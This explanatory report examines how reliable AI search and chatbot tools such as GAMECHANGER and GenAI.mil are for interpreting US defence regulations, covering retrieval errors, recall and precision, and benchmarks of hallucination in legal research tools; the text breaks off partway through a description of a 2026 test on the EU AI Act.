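# Reliability of AI-enabled policy and regulatory analysis in defence administration

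## How defence rules are made and what AI tools now do with them

AI-enabled policy and regulatory analysis in defence administration is the use of software, now mostly chatbots and search tools, to find, interpret, sort and draft the rules, reports and policy papers used to run defence ministries and armed forces. These documents determine who may enlist, what a commander may buy and which records a clerk must keep. The tools are fast, but it is harder to establish how often they are right, and much of what officials say publicly about them concerns time saved or numbers of users.

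Most of the public record comes from the US Department of Defense (DoD), which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. President Trump adopted the new name by executive order, but officially changing it requires an act of Congress (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Both names appear in current documents, so a search for only one may miss relevant material.

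### The order of authority

US defence rules form a hierarchy, in which a higher rule overrides a lower one that conflicts with it. Statutes passed by Congress are at the top. Executive orders, by which the President directs the executive branch, come next, followed by regulations in the Code of Federal Regulations (CFR), which can bind the public as well as officials. DoD policy documents, known as issuances, rank below these, and the regulations of the Army, the Navy and the other services are at the bottom.

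Under section 504 of Title 10 of the US Code, an applicant with a felony conviction may not enlist in the Army, though the service secretary may authorise an exception in a meritorious case. Part 66 of Title 32 of the CFR contains the qualification standards for enlistment and the provisions on waivers, and DoD Instruction 1304.26 covers the same subjects for the services. Recruiters use Army Regulation 601-210 to find out which waiver the applicant needs and who can approve it. Not all enlistment rules involve an executive order, but the President can issue one, as Trump did in January 2025 when he ordered DoD to revise its separate instruction on medical standards for enlistment.

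The recruiter works from the Army regulation, the bottom layer of the rules. If DoD has revised its instruction and the Army has not yet updated its regulation to match, both the recruiter and a chatbot can quote the regulation word for word and still be wrong.

### How an issuance comes about

DoD Instruction 5025.01 sets the procedure for writing DoD issuances and provides for five types. The current version, the Department of War's *DoW Issuances Program* (2026), took effect on 20 January 2026.

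| Type | Content | Length | Who normally approves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | Policy, delegated authority and responsibilities; no procedures | 12 pages, charters excepted | Secretary or Deputy Secretary |
| Instruction | Policy and responsibilities in one functional area; general procedures allowed | 50 pages a volume | A principal staff assistant, such as an under secretary |
| Manual | Detailed procedures for carrying out a directive or instruction | 100 pages a volume | A principal staff assistant, the principal deputy or certain other Senate-confirmed officials |
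| Directive-type memorandum | Urgent policy or procedure, valid for two years unless extended | 20 pages | Depends on the content |
| Administrative instruction | Rules for headquarters offices, defence agencies and others that share the same support services | 50 pages | Director of Administration and Management, or the head of the support service |

Each issuance has a policy owner, the office responsible for the text and for keeping it current (DoD calls this the "office of primary responsibility"). An action officer in that office drafts the text and circulates it internally, with no set deadline. The Directives Division, which runs the process, then reviews the draft for format and compliance. The owner may also ask DoD's lawyers for an early opinion, called the legal objection review.

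The draft then goes to formal coordination. Every component to which it assigns duties has 30 workdays to respond, as do the Inspector General and the Director of Administration and Management, whom the owner must always consult. A component can agree, agree with comments, decline to comment or object. Components usually object on the grounds that the draft would break the law, conflict with existing policy, endanger lives needlessly or burden them unreasonably. The action officer gathers the comments in a single matrix and rules on each one. The Department of War's *Processing DoW Issuances* (2025), a guide for action officers, covers this step in some detail. If the owner cannot settle an objection, the memorandum to the approving official must present both sides.

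The lawyers then carry out a second review, for legal sufficiency, and this one is compulsory. A security office clears anything meant for public release, the responsible official approves the text, and the Directives Division publishes it. The timetable allots 160 workdays after drafting for a new issuance, or 192 with the early legal opinion, and 91 for a directive-type memorandum. Actual times may well be longer.

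Cancelling an issuance takes less time, 51 workdays. The owner must consult at least the components that coordinated on the last version and obtain a legal sufficiency review. If someone contests the cancellation, an official at least as senior as the one who approved the issuance must decide. Once the issuance is cancelled, the Directives Division moves its text from the active list to a searchable database of cancelled issuances.

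Several details of this system can cause errors in software. An amended issuance keeps its original publication date, with the date of the change underneath, so a 2012 instruction may contain text from last year. The Secretary and Deputy Secretary can also make policy by memorandum, outside the issuance process. The public cannot read those memorandums on the Directives Division's website, so a tool built on public documents will miss them. Where a rule affects the public, the owner must put it in the CFR and cite it in the issuance without repeating it, which can leave part of an answer outside the issuance.

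Instruction 5025.01 also contains a contradiction. According to its table of issuance types, the Directives Division evaluates issuances more than 10 years old and may propose their removal to the Director of Administration and Management. In paragraph 5.1.e, the age is 20 years, the test is whether the outdated policy harms the department, and the recommendation goes to the owner's principal staff assistant. A chatbot asked when DoD reviews its old rules could give either answer, with an accurate quotation and a correct citation. A good answer would include both passages and refer the reader to the policy owner.

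### Five tasks and the choices they feed

Search is the oldest of the five tasks that staff now give to these tools. Software such as DoD's policy search tool GAMECHANGER returns documents for a person to read. An officer whose search returns nothing may conclude that no rule applies and act accordingly.

Some AI tools answer questions about rules, so users don't have to read the rules themselves. Army recruiters can ask a chatbot called Staff Sgt. Star which waiver an applicant needs or how to process one, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. A wrong answer could lead a recruiter to turn away an eligible applicant. Mark Rodriguez, the Army specialist who described the chatbot, said that it draws on approved business processes and system guidance and reduces demands on senior recruiters. A reduced workload does not show how often the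 chatbot answers waiver questions correctly.

Bulk classification means labelling every document in a large set, for instance as "required by statute" or "not required by statute". Officials can use the labels to choose which rules to cancel, and nobody is likely to reread thousands of documents to check the labels.

Drafting covers memorandums, contract papers, issuances and reports to Congress, which officials sign and others rely on. Comparing options is the least standardised of the five. A tool sets out the costs and merits of alternative budgets or strategies, and its summary can influence which programme is funded.

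One product may do several of these jobs. According to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Partners With OpenAI to Add ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, OpenAI says it designed ChatGPT to help service members summarise and analyse policy and guidance, draft and review procurement documents, and produce compliance checklists. A tool can fail at each of these jobs in different ways, so a good result on one is poor evidence about another.

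### What the technical terms mean

A large language model (LLM) is trained on large amounts of text and produces an answer by predicting likely words. Training makes it generally familiar with how military regulations read, but prediction alone does not check a sentence against the rule in force. Vincent describes the output of such systems as "convincing but not always correct". A hallucination is a statement or citation by an LLM that is false or that its sources do not support, such as a citation to an invented paragraph number in a real instruction.

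Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the usual remedy. The software first searches a corpus, the set of documents available to the tool, for passages that seem relevant to the question. It then gives those passages to the LLM with the question, and the LLM uses them to write an answer, preferably with citations. This helps, but the search can still return the wrong passage, perhaps from a cancelled version, or the LLM can misread the right one. A user who sees only a fluent paragraph with a citation cannot easily tell whether either error has occurred, or which one.

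Two measures describe how well a tool finds or flags things. Recall is the share of the relevant items that it finds; precision is the share of the items it flags that are truly relevant:

recall = correct flags ÷ all relevant items

precision = correct flags ÷ all flags

Suppose that 40 issuances in a corpus of 1,000 contain a duty to report to Congress, and that a tool flags 50 issuances, 30 of them correctly. Its recall is 30/40, or 75%, and its precision is 30/50, or 60%. With 10 omissions and 20 false alarms, it has made 30 mistakes in all, so a vendor could truthfully call it 97% accurate even though it missed a quarter of the issuances that contain the duty. A tool that flagged nothing would be 96% accurate. Whether recall or precision matters more depends on the job. False alarms waste reading time, while an omission may go unnoticed until somebody breaks the rule.

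Validation is evidence that a tool is accurate enough for a stated use. Testers typically get this evidence by comparing the tool's output with reference answers that experts have agreed. In Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says good testing also helps operators understand a system's strengths and limitations.

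Security authorisation is approval to run a system on a government network, and it concerns the protection of data. DoD grades cloud services by Impact Level, and Level 5 covers sensitive information that is neither public nor classified. Staff may enter a draft instruction into a chatbot with Level 5 approval, but the approval does not cover whether the chatbot will summarise the draft correctly. Announcements that call a platform "secure" do not address this either.

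### GenAI.mil

DoD's main platform for this work is GenAI.mil, a web portal where staff can use commercial LLMs. It opened in December 2025 with an email inviting employees to try a special version of Google's Gemini that had Level 5 approval (Lopez, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*). By then, the Air Force Research Laboratory had already built a chatbot called NIPRGPT, and the Army had one called CamoGPT. The Department of the Air Force is phasing out NIPRGPT in favour of the new portal (Collins, 2026, *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation*), and every service except the Coast Guard has adopted GenAI.mil.

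Early users praised it for memorandums, slides and award packages, though some doubted that it offered much beyond a commercial product. Gemini's RAG system grounds its answers in cached Google search results. DoD promoted this as a protection against hallucination, but BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports that some service members feared the results would compromise the integrity of the data. The worry seems reasonable for questions about regulations, because under Instruction 5025.01 an issuance has authority only if it is on the Directives Division's website, and an internet search can just as easily return an old copy from a base's web page.

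On 31 August 2026 DoD announced two more models, OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and Starshield AI's Grok for Government, both at Level 5. ChatGPT Mil offers chat, file uploads, projects and custom versions of the chatbot for repeated tasks, and DoD's release lists policy among the kinds of document-heavy work it supports. Grok offers a choice of reasoning modes, customisable workspaces and "playbooks" that users can save and rerun. DoD had also planned to add Anthropic's Claude, but the two sides fell out over contractual limits the company wanted on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons. Vincent reports that DoD then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and that a federal judge ruled the designation illegal in late August.

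Lopez presents the three models as a chance to get "a first, second and third opinion". This helps somewhat when an answer is doubtful, but three models that rely on the same outdated regulation will give the same answer. Staff also have little to guide their choice of model. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Nextgov, 2026) quotes an unnamed DoD official who liked Gemini for search and ChatGPT for "text-based work", but this is a personal preference, not a test result.

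Staff can also use the platform to build agents, which are LLMs given instructions for carrying out a task with several steps. In March 2026, Google announced Agent Designer, a tool for building agents with little or no programming. By April, officials were citing a figure of 100,000 agents. Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, repeats the figure as "more than 100,000" in July. This is the number of agents staff have made, and it does not show how many of them anyone still uses or has ever checked.

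The user numbers also come from officials. James Mazol, a deputy under secretary, estimated that about 80,000 people in DoD used generative AI before GenAI.mil. The platform passed one million unique users in its first two months, according to the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*, and 1.2 million by April. Hale (2026), in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*, reports 1.5 million for June, and Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, reports nearly 1.7 million for the start of July. On 22 September, Mazol still put the total at 1.7 million, out of a workforce of three million, and said about half a million people used the platform almost every day, according to Harper's *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (2026).

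A day later Cameron Stanley, DoD's chief digital and AI officer, said that up to two million people a week were using the platform, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. The two figures cannot both be right if they count the same thing, because the platform cannot have more users in a week than it has had in total. Mazol may have been repeating the July total, or Stanley may have meant visits. Either way, the platform has spread very quickly, and the half-million daily users are probably the better guide to how much routine paperwork now passes through an LLM.

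## Searching the body of defence policy

Staff have to find a rule before they can interpret or amend it, so a mistake in search carries over into every later task. From May 2020 to June 2026, DoD's main tool for finding policy was GAMECHANGER, a search engine that the consulting firm Booz Allen built with a small team of officials. It ran on Advana, DoD's central data platform, and anyone with a DoD identity card and access to the unclassified network could use it. The fullest account is a case study by Brookings, a Washington think tank, which draws on interviews with developers and users and on usage data from Booz Allen. The study doesn't test GAMECHANGER's accuracy, and neither DoD nor Booz Allen appears to have published such a test.

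### How policy search works

A program called a crawler first collects the documents from their owners' websites and databases. A parser then turns each file into plain text and picks out details such as its number, its date and the documents it cites. DoD Advana's public code on GitHub has separate components for the parser, the data and the web pages that users see. Parsing can introduce errors. If the parser misreads one digit of a citation on a scanned page from the 1980s, the citation will lead to the wrong instruction or to none.

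The next step is to build an index, which, like the index of a book, lists where each word appears. The software can then find the documents that contain a search term without rereading the whole corpus. According to Booz Allen's *Super Intelligence Simplifies DOD Decision Making*, GAMECHANGER used Elasticsearch, a common search package, for this step.

A search for "felony waiver" may match hundreds of documents, so the software has to rank them. Elasticsearch's standard formula gives more weight to rare words. In a corpus of 50,000 documents, a word that occurs in 500 of them gets a weight of about ln(50,000/500), or 4.6, while a word that occurs in 48,000 gets about 0.04. A document scores higher if it contains the rare words several times, but the formula lowers the scores of long documents because they contain more words overall.

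Searching by matching words can miss a relevant rule when its wording differs from the user's. A recruiter who types "criminal record" may need a passage that contains only "conduct waiver". Booz Allen says it therefore added language models further trained on policy text and used records of users' behaviour to improve the ranking. A badly ranked document may stay badly ranked when the software learns from clicks, because users cannot click on a document they are never shown.

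Finally, the software builds a graph in which each document is a point and each citation is a line between two points. Someone reading an Army regulation can follow its citations up to the DoD instruction and the statute, or start from an instruction and see which regulations cite it and may need revision. This was probably GAMECHANGER's most useful addition to ordinary search, since a document that shares no words with the query may still cite, or be cited by, one that does.

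### From decision aid to search engine

Jacqueline Tame, whom Brookings describes as the founder, wanted something more ambitious. She had seen planning for counterterrorism missions suffer because nobody was sure which policies applied. Operators in the field put their questions to lawyers far away, who lacked the context and often answered slowly and vaguely. Tame's tool would take the details of a mission, analyse the relevant policies and report which actions they permitted, or whether a lawyer needed to look further. It would also show where policies were out of date or contradicted one another. (DIA's *GAMECHANGER* (2022), an article from the Defense Intelligence Agency, traces the project to the office of the under secretary for intelligence and gives much of the credit to Jonathan Terrell, an officer on rotation there in 2019.)

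In late 2018 Tame took the idea to the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), then DoD's AI office, which made it a flagship project. The officials' first version was code that found connections across a set of policy documents. Security rules kept them from moving it off individual computers to a shared network and from using the free software tools they needed, so they pressed for a contractor. Booz Allen took over development in early 2020 with a combined team of 25 to 30 people. The company was able to work outside government networks because much of the material was public. Brookings puts the programme's funding between 2019 and 2024 at $8 million to $15 million.

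By then Tame had taken a more senior job at JAIC and had less time for the project. Without her, the team decided to build what it called "a DOD policy Google". Brookings attributes the change largely to her departure, and its interviews support that, but the original plan was also much harder to carry out. A search engine can return Army Regulation 601-210 and leave the recruiter to read it. A decision aid would have to apply the regulation to an applicant's conviction, check that no higher rule overrides it, and identify questions it cannot answer reliably. Its errors would also be more dangerous, because a user who sees the answer "permitted" has little reason to check further.

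The new aim changed who the tool was for. The team designed it for five types of user, all civilians who write, research, review or manage policy. These specialists still had to summarise and compare policies themselves. But anyone in DoD who occasionally needed to look up a rule could use a search box, and the user base grew well beyond policy offices.

### What the usage figures measure

Brookings reports growth from about 20 users to 21,000 between 2022 and 2025. The starting date must be wrong, because JAIC's *Meet the Gamechanging App That Uses AI to Simplify DoD Policy Making* (2021) already reported 7,000 users, and Brookings itself says the 20 were the group that tried the earliest version. The growth probably began in 2020. Further counts appear in a notice that JAIC published when it handed the tool to DoD's comptroller in February 2022, and in a promotional leaflet by the Chief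 Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which absorbed JAIC later that year.

| Date | Source | Users | Searches to date | Documents | Collections they came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | JAIC | 7,000 | 101,000 | not given | not given |
| February 2022 | JAIC | 7,500 | not given | 38,000 | 28 |
| January 2024 | CDAO | 14,000 | 533,000 | 57,000 | 46 |
| 2025 | Brookings | 21,000 | not given | not given | 53 |

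The January 2024 figures average about 38 searches per user in less than four years, which is plausible for a reference tool but far below daily use. The developers knew little about the users because privacy rules prevented them from recording people's offices or job roles.

Brookings also reports an "open rate" of roughly 20% to 40%, and says that the number of documents returned per search has fallen noticeably while the number opened has stayed fairly stable. It interprets this as a sign that results have become more accurate and relevant. That may be right, but the same figures would appear if the software had started omitting documents that users needed. Suppose that eight documents bear on a question. An early version returns 100 results, including six of the eight, and a later version returns 40, including four. Precision has risen from 6% to 10%, but recall has dropped from 75% to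 50%. If users open the same number of results each time, the usage data will look like an improvement.

A user may also open the wrong document. Someone who reads last year's version of an instruction and is satisfied with it leaves the same record as someone who finds the current text. To tell the two apart, a tester needs a list of the documents each search should have found.

### How much time it saved

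The users whom Brookings interviewed were enthusiastic. One manager described an officer who looks after 42 personnel policies and works on four or five at a time. Checking the references in one policy might take her three hours, because she had to search several separate systems, but with GAMECHANGER she could probably do it in 10 minutes. Others said that the tool found related documents that a manual search would have missed, and one called it a "layer of assurance". These accounts come from heavy users, and the three hours is the manager's illustration, not a timed result. The claim is still believable, because using one search box instead of several is bound to save some time. CDAO later made a much larger claim, that the tool often cut research "from months down to hours", but gave no data for it.

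A member of the development team gave Brookings a larger estimate of about 1,400 hours of DoD time per policy, on the basis that a review generally takes seven hours and more than 50 organisations often review each policy. But seven hours at each of 50 organisations is 350 hours. Reaching 1,400 would take 200 reviews, perhaps because four people in each organisation read the draft or because it goes round four times, but neither assumption appears in the estimate.

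The developer then multiplied 1,400 by 12 policies a month to get 16,800 hours, or 700 days, of "opportunity to save". At 350 hours per policy, the monthly total is 4,200 hours. The 700 days are also 24-hour days; 16,800 hours is 2,100 eight-hour working days. More importantly, the total includes all the time reviewers spend, and search can save only the part they spend looking for documents. They still have to read the draft and decide whether their organisation can accept it. If searching takes one of the seven hours and the tool eliminates it, 50 reviews take 50 fewer hours. Nobody has published a measurement of how much review time goes to searching.

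### Similar text and conflicting rules

In its leaflet, CDAO advertised "tools for gap and duplication/conflict analysis" and promised to help end the cycle of conflicting and redundant policy. Brookings found that GAMECHANGER did not reconcile policies. It could find a document and show what it cited, but it did not use AI to check whether the documents agreed.

The two accounts differ mainly over what counts as analysis. In 2021 JAIC announced a comparison tool that would let users upload a draft and see which existing documents, paragraphs or sentences resembled it. The leaflet lists a similar function. This helps drafters find duplication, because they can see that another office has already written much the same rule. It is less useful for finding conflicts. "Keep the record for three years" and "keep the record for seven years" are nearly identical as text, and so are two rules that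 both set the period at three years. The software would flag both pairs for the same reason, and a person would have to spot the contradiction. Two rules can also conflict without resembling each other, for instance if one requires an office to publish its contracts and the other forbids it to release suppliers' names.

Newer models can attempt the comparison itself, though not yet reliably. *Policy Central* (2026) tested a two-stage system on police policies. In the first stage, a model compared the provisions of one document with a section of another to find possible matches. In the second, a model labelled each match as a conflict, a redundancy or a mere similarity. The system found and correctly labelled 60 of the 127 pairs that had one of these relationships (47% recall). It did better on conflicts, finding 16 of 26. It also wrongly flagged 20 of 175 unrelated pairs.

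The system reached these results after several rounds of fixes, and an early version had a recall of 26%. One of the larger gains came from giving the model about 1,500 provisions at a time instead of about 6,000, which more than doubled the cost of a run. The test was also easier than a drafter's real task, because the system was given the section containing the matching text and did not have to find it among thousands of documents. A police force could use such a tool to find some of the contradictions in its policies. But the system missed 10 of the 26 conflicts, so a search that found none would be poor evidence that none exist, and defence policy is unlikely to be simpler than police policy.

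### What a search can miss

GAMECHANGER was missing relevant documents in 2021, when JAIC told users that it had "every relevant document already integrated". Advana could not compel any part of DoD to share its data, so the team had to persuade each office, and Brookings describes the resulting corpus of 53 sources as substantial but incomplete. Users could ask the team to add a document, but only if they already knew that it existed. The count of 57,000 documents is little help in judging how complete the corpus is, because nobody has published the number it should contain.

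GAMECHANGER took in unclassified policy and ran on the unclassified network, so a classified directive that changed the answer would not appear in the results. The user would not necessarily know that anything was missing.

Missing documents are especially hard to notice because a search engine usually returns something else. *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers* (2026) describes an example from a civilian tool for AI policy. Its makers asked which section of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026 created AI research institutes. That year's act was not in the corpus, so the software returned similar provisions from earlier years' acts. The LLM that wrote the answer sometimes presented these as the 2026 provisions. Additional training helped with this mislabelling, but the software still could not retrieve the missing act.

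Superseded documents cause a similar problem even when the current one is in the corpus. Two versions of an instruction may share nearly all their words, which gives a text-based ranking little basis for placing the new one first. *Didact* (2026) describes a search tool for Australian defence that ranked the right document first for 34 of 50 test questions. Most of the 16 misses were documents on related subjects from the same series. *Didact* also reports that the retrieved text covered the reference answer in about 90% of cases, according to an LLM judge. That is reassuring for general questions but less so for questions about rules, because a passage from the wrong document may have no authority, however well it matches.

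Filtering by age doesn't solve this. The Department of War's *DoW Directives*, the official list of directives in force, includes a 1983 directive on student meals, last changed in 1991, and a 1989 directive on active-duty service that has no recorded changes. A tool that hid everything older than 20 years would hide both. The tool needs a record of each document's status that is updated quickly when the status changes. According to CDAO's leaflet, GAMECHANGER updated its documents every seven days, so even when everything worked, a new rule could be missing for up to a week.

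Users did not necessarily allow for this. In *Disruptive by Design*, a column from the military communications association AFCEA, the defence financial manager Jennifer Miller wrote that thanks to GAMECHANGER she no longer worried about whether she had the latest version of a regulation. She had tried the tool and found it very fast, but did not describe checking its versions against the official site.

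Some official evidence suggests that updates could fail unnoticed. In May 2026 DoD's Inspector General published *Audit of Interface Controls Over the DoW’s Advancing Analytics Repository*, which examined how Advana received data from 387 non-financial systems. CDAO had no platform-wide checks that the data arrived accurate and complete, and it did not automatically notify a source's owner when a transfer failed. Officials replied that they had not thought the federal security standard behind these controls applied to every source, and they also blamed staff shortages. Ten of the 12 recommendations were unresolved when the report came out. The auditors looked closely at only three systems, none of them for policy search, and did not check whether the data itself was right. The audit is therefore indirect evidence about GAMECHANGER, but it weakens any argument that the underlying platform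 would have detected a missing instruction.

All these gaps matter more when an answer depends on several documents together. Suppose that a recruiter's question turns on a statute, a part of the CFR, a DoD instruction, an Army regulation and a recent memorandum that changes one of them. The search tool finds each with a probability of 0.9, and a miss on one does not affect the others. The chance of finding all five is

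0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59

So a tool with an average recall of 90% gives the recruiter the complete set of five only 59% of the time. To find all five in 90% of searches, it would have to find each one about 98% of the time.

In practice, misses are not independent. If the tool has no access to the Army's collection, it will miss every Army document at once. Without the assumption of independence, the chance of finding all five documents can be anywhere from 50% to 90%. It reaches 90% only if the misses always coincide, in which case the other 10% of searches find nothing and the recruiter has a reason to ask someone. Finding four of the five is more worrying, because the result looks complete.

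High reported recall can therefore mean quite different things. *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark* (2025), a test of legal search, scores its housing law questions by whether the software found at least one relevant passage and, separately, by whether it found all of them, which can be as many as 10. In the recruiter's case the first score would be almost 100% and the second 59%. One good document may be enough for someone who needs a way into an unfamiliar subject, since its references lead to others, but someone who has to certify that a draft conflicts with no existing rule needs every relevant document.

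### The move to GenAI.mil

The Deputy Secretary's memorandum of 9 January 2026, *Transforming Advana to Accelerate Artificial Intelligence and Enhance Auditability* (Department of War, 2026), ordered a restructuring of Advana. It gave CDAO and the comptroller 60 days to review every application on the platform, and required them to move or drop those that did not serve the financial audit or another critical purpose.

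CDAO (2026) publicly announced on 23 June, three days before GAMECHANGER closed, that policy search would move to GenAI.mil. Its head, Cameron Stanley, said that all employees could reach the new platform, that they would be more likely to see notices of changes, and that the tool would gain new users, but he did not give accuracy as a reason for the move. A second notice, which CDAO (2026) issued on 26 June as the old application closed, added that users would have only "beta access" to policy search at first, with the full version expected later in the summer. GAMECHANGER's data, more than 50,000 documents, would go first into Gemini Enterprise.

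As of early October, CDAO does not appear to have announced the full version or published a comparison of search quality before and after the move, though it may have run one internally. Its *Analytic Tools* page still listed GAMECHANGER as "in production" in July, with a link for new users, so the lack of an announcement is weak evidence about what staff can now use.

Better access is a benefit, because many people had heard of GAMECHANGER only by word of mouth. It is unclear from the two notices whether the reference graph and search filters survived. Without the graph, users lose the easiest way to notice a missing document. Brookings had warned that general AI tools, unlike GAMECHANGER, are not tuned to the language of DoD policy, which makes omissions and errors more likely. A Google grant fund supported the Brookings study, though this warning hardly favours Google. The models have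 improved quickly, and the new search could well be better than the old one. CDAO could test this by running the same searches through both, because GAMECHANGER's code is public and its documents have moved to the new platform.

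## Answering questions from regulations

Unlike GAMECHANGER, the chatbots on GenAI.mil can answer questions about rules directly. Personnel offices may soon have similar tools. In August 2026, the software company Salesforce announced that DoD and the Army's Human Resources Command had approved its AI agents for work with sensitive information, according to *Pentagon ready to deploy Salesforce AI agents for admin tasks* (Terrill, 2026). This approval is a security authorisation and does not establish that the agents answer soldiers' questions about pay or leave correctly.

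### How RAG produces an answer

An invented travel rule shows how RAG works. A captain returns from six weeks at an allied headquarters and asks a chatbot, "How long do I have to file my travel claim?" Chapter 3 of the current instruction, issued in 2025, gives travellers five working days, but chapter 9 gives staff attached to an allied headquarters 30 days, so the correct answer is 30 days. The corpus still contains the superseded 2021 instruction, which gave everyone 15 days.

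Before anyone asks a question, the software splits every document into passages, often of a few hundred words. A split can separate a rule from the words that limit it. If chapter 9 says on its first page that it covers staff at allied headquarters and gives the deadline on its third, the passage with the deadline may not mention allied headquarters.

A program called an embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, which is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. This lets the software match "submit a voucher" with "file a claim". The software turns the question into a vector in the same way and compares it with each passage, usually by cosine similarity:

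cos(q, p) = (q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + qₙpₙ) ÷ (√(q₁² + … + qₙ²) × √(p₁² + … + pₙ²))

Here q is the question's vector, p is the passage's, and each has n numbers. The score is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic short, that each vector has only two numbers and that the question's is (4, 3). If the 2021 passage has the vector (12, 5), its score is

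(4 × 12 + 3 × 5) ÷ (5 × 13) = 63 ÷ 65 ≈ 0.97

| Passage | Vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 instruction, chapter 3: file travel claims within 15 days (superseded) | (12, 5) | 0.97 |
| 2025 instruction, chapter 3: submit vouchers within five working days | (3, 4) | 0.96 |
| 2025 instruction, chapter 6: file claims for moving household goods within 45 days | (24, 7) | 0.94 |
| 2025 instruction, chapter 9: 30 days for staff attached to an allied headquarters | (5, 12) | 0.86 |

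The superseded passage ranks first because its wording is closest to the captain's and the formula does not account for whether a document is in force. If the software passes on only the top three passages, the LLM never receives the one that answers her question. The captain is partly responsible because she did not mention the allied headquarters, but an experienced clerk would have asked where she had been.

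Many systems try to improve this ranking. The tool described in *Automated Call for Action* (2026), which screens for possible breaches of environmental permits, combines the vector ranking with one based on word matching. A second model then rescores each top-ranked passage by processing it together with the question. This should help with the household goods example, but a second model given only the text has no better way of detecting that the 2021 instruction is no longer in force.

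Finally, the software gives the LLM the question and the top passages, usually with an instruction to answer only from those passages and cite them. The LLM may still fill gaps with something from its training data. If it writes the citations itself, it can invent one. Some systems prevent this by linking only to passages that the search returned, which guarantees that the cited document exists but not that it supports the sentence.

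### How answers go wrong

The captain could receive any of these answers:

| Error | Answer | Where it enters |
|---|---|---|
| Superseded rule | "15 days (2021 instruction, chapter 3)" | The corpus or the ranking |
| Missed passage | "Five working days (2025 instruction, chapter 3)" | The ranking; the LLM never received chapter 9 |
| Ignored exception | "Five working days (2025 instruction, chapter 3)" | The writing; the LLM received chapter 9 and did not apply it |
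| Real citation that does not support the claim | "30 days (2025 instruction, chapter 3)" | The writing; the chapter exists but gives a different deadline |
| Invented citation | "30 days (2025 instruction, paragraph 9.14)", when chapter 9 ends at 9.8 | The writing |
| Answer where no rule exists | "Yes, you can claim for a local SIM card", when no rule mentions SIM cards | The ranking returns the nearest passages anyway, and the LLM builds an answer from them |

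A tool can give the same wrong answer because it did not retrieve the relevant passage or because the LLM received the passage but did not apply an exception in it. These errors need different fixes. A tester has to see which passages the LLM received to tell them apart, so a tool that does not record those passages is hard to fix.

Invented citations attract the most attention and are probably the easiest errors to catch, because software can check whether the cited paragraph exists. A real citation that doesn't support the claim is harder to catch, because somebody has to read the paragraph. Reading it is still not enough to catch a superseded rule or a missing exception. The captain could find the words "five working days" in chapter 3 and wrongly conclude that the chatbot was right.

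When no rule covers a question, a tool can at best report that it found none in its corpus and name the policy owner. It cannot establish that no rule exists unless the corpus is complete, and DoD's corpus is incomplete. Refusing to answer is safer than inventing a rule, but a tool that refuses too often is of little use.

### Legal research tools in 2024

Lawyers had access to RAG products early, and some suppliers promoted them as a way to eliminate hallucination. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested the LexisNexis product and two from Thomson Reuters with 202 questions on American law, which they registered publicly beforehand. Eighty were general research questions, 70 depended on a particular place or time, 30 asked for simple facts, and 22 contained a false premise.

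Legal experts marked the answers by hand. A second marker rechecked 48 of them and agreed with the original mark 85% of the time. Refusals, and correct answers without citations, counted as incomplete, not as hallucinated.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
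| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

The last column shows hallucinated answers as a share of accurate and hallucinated answers combined. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI have the same overall hallucination rate of 17%, but Ask Practical Law AI's rate is that low mainly because it gave incomplete answers. When it gave a full answer with sources, it was wrong almost half the time. All three tools still hallucinated less than GPT-4 without retrieval.

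The causes of hallucinations also differed. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of those from Lexis+ AI, and sources that did not legally apply contributed to 38%. Westlaw's tool often found useful sources but misread them, and reasoning errors contributed to 61% of its hallucinations. A stronger LLM would probably have helped Westlaw's tool more than Lexis+ AI.

Several of the errors would be familiar to people who work with defence rules. Westlaw's tool claimed that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a question of federal law, which it cannot do, much as an Army regulation cannot override a statute. The tool also repeated points from overruled cases without citing those cases. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software suppressed citations to cases marked as bad law. If so, readers saw the error without the citation that could have alerted them to it.

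Ask Practical Law AI overlooked an exception described in an article it cited. It was asked whether courts in the Fifth Circuit, a group of southern states, could bar a person under a domestic-violence restraining order from buying a gun, and it answered yes. According to the article, federal law contained such a ban, but the Fifth Circuit's appeals court had struck it down. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in June 2024, two months after the test, so reference answers, like regulations, can quickly go out of date.

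These results are out of date because the products have since changed. Most of the questions also concerned court decisions, which are harder to reduce to a rule than a travel instruction is. The marking was lenient in counting a partial answer as correct if nothing in it was false, so an answer that gave a general rule but left out an exception could pass.

### Tests with current models

Newer models do much better on a single regulation. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) reports a competition on the EU AI Act run by the German company regenold. Experts wrote or edited 110 questions and, for each one, listed up to five points the answer had to contain and the articles it should cite. Five specialist tools competed with three off-the-shelf systems. An LLM marked the answers, and a human reviewer who checked 50 of its decisions agreed with all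 of them.

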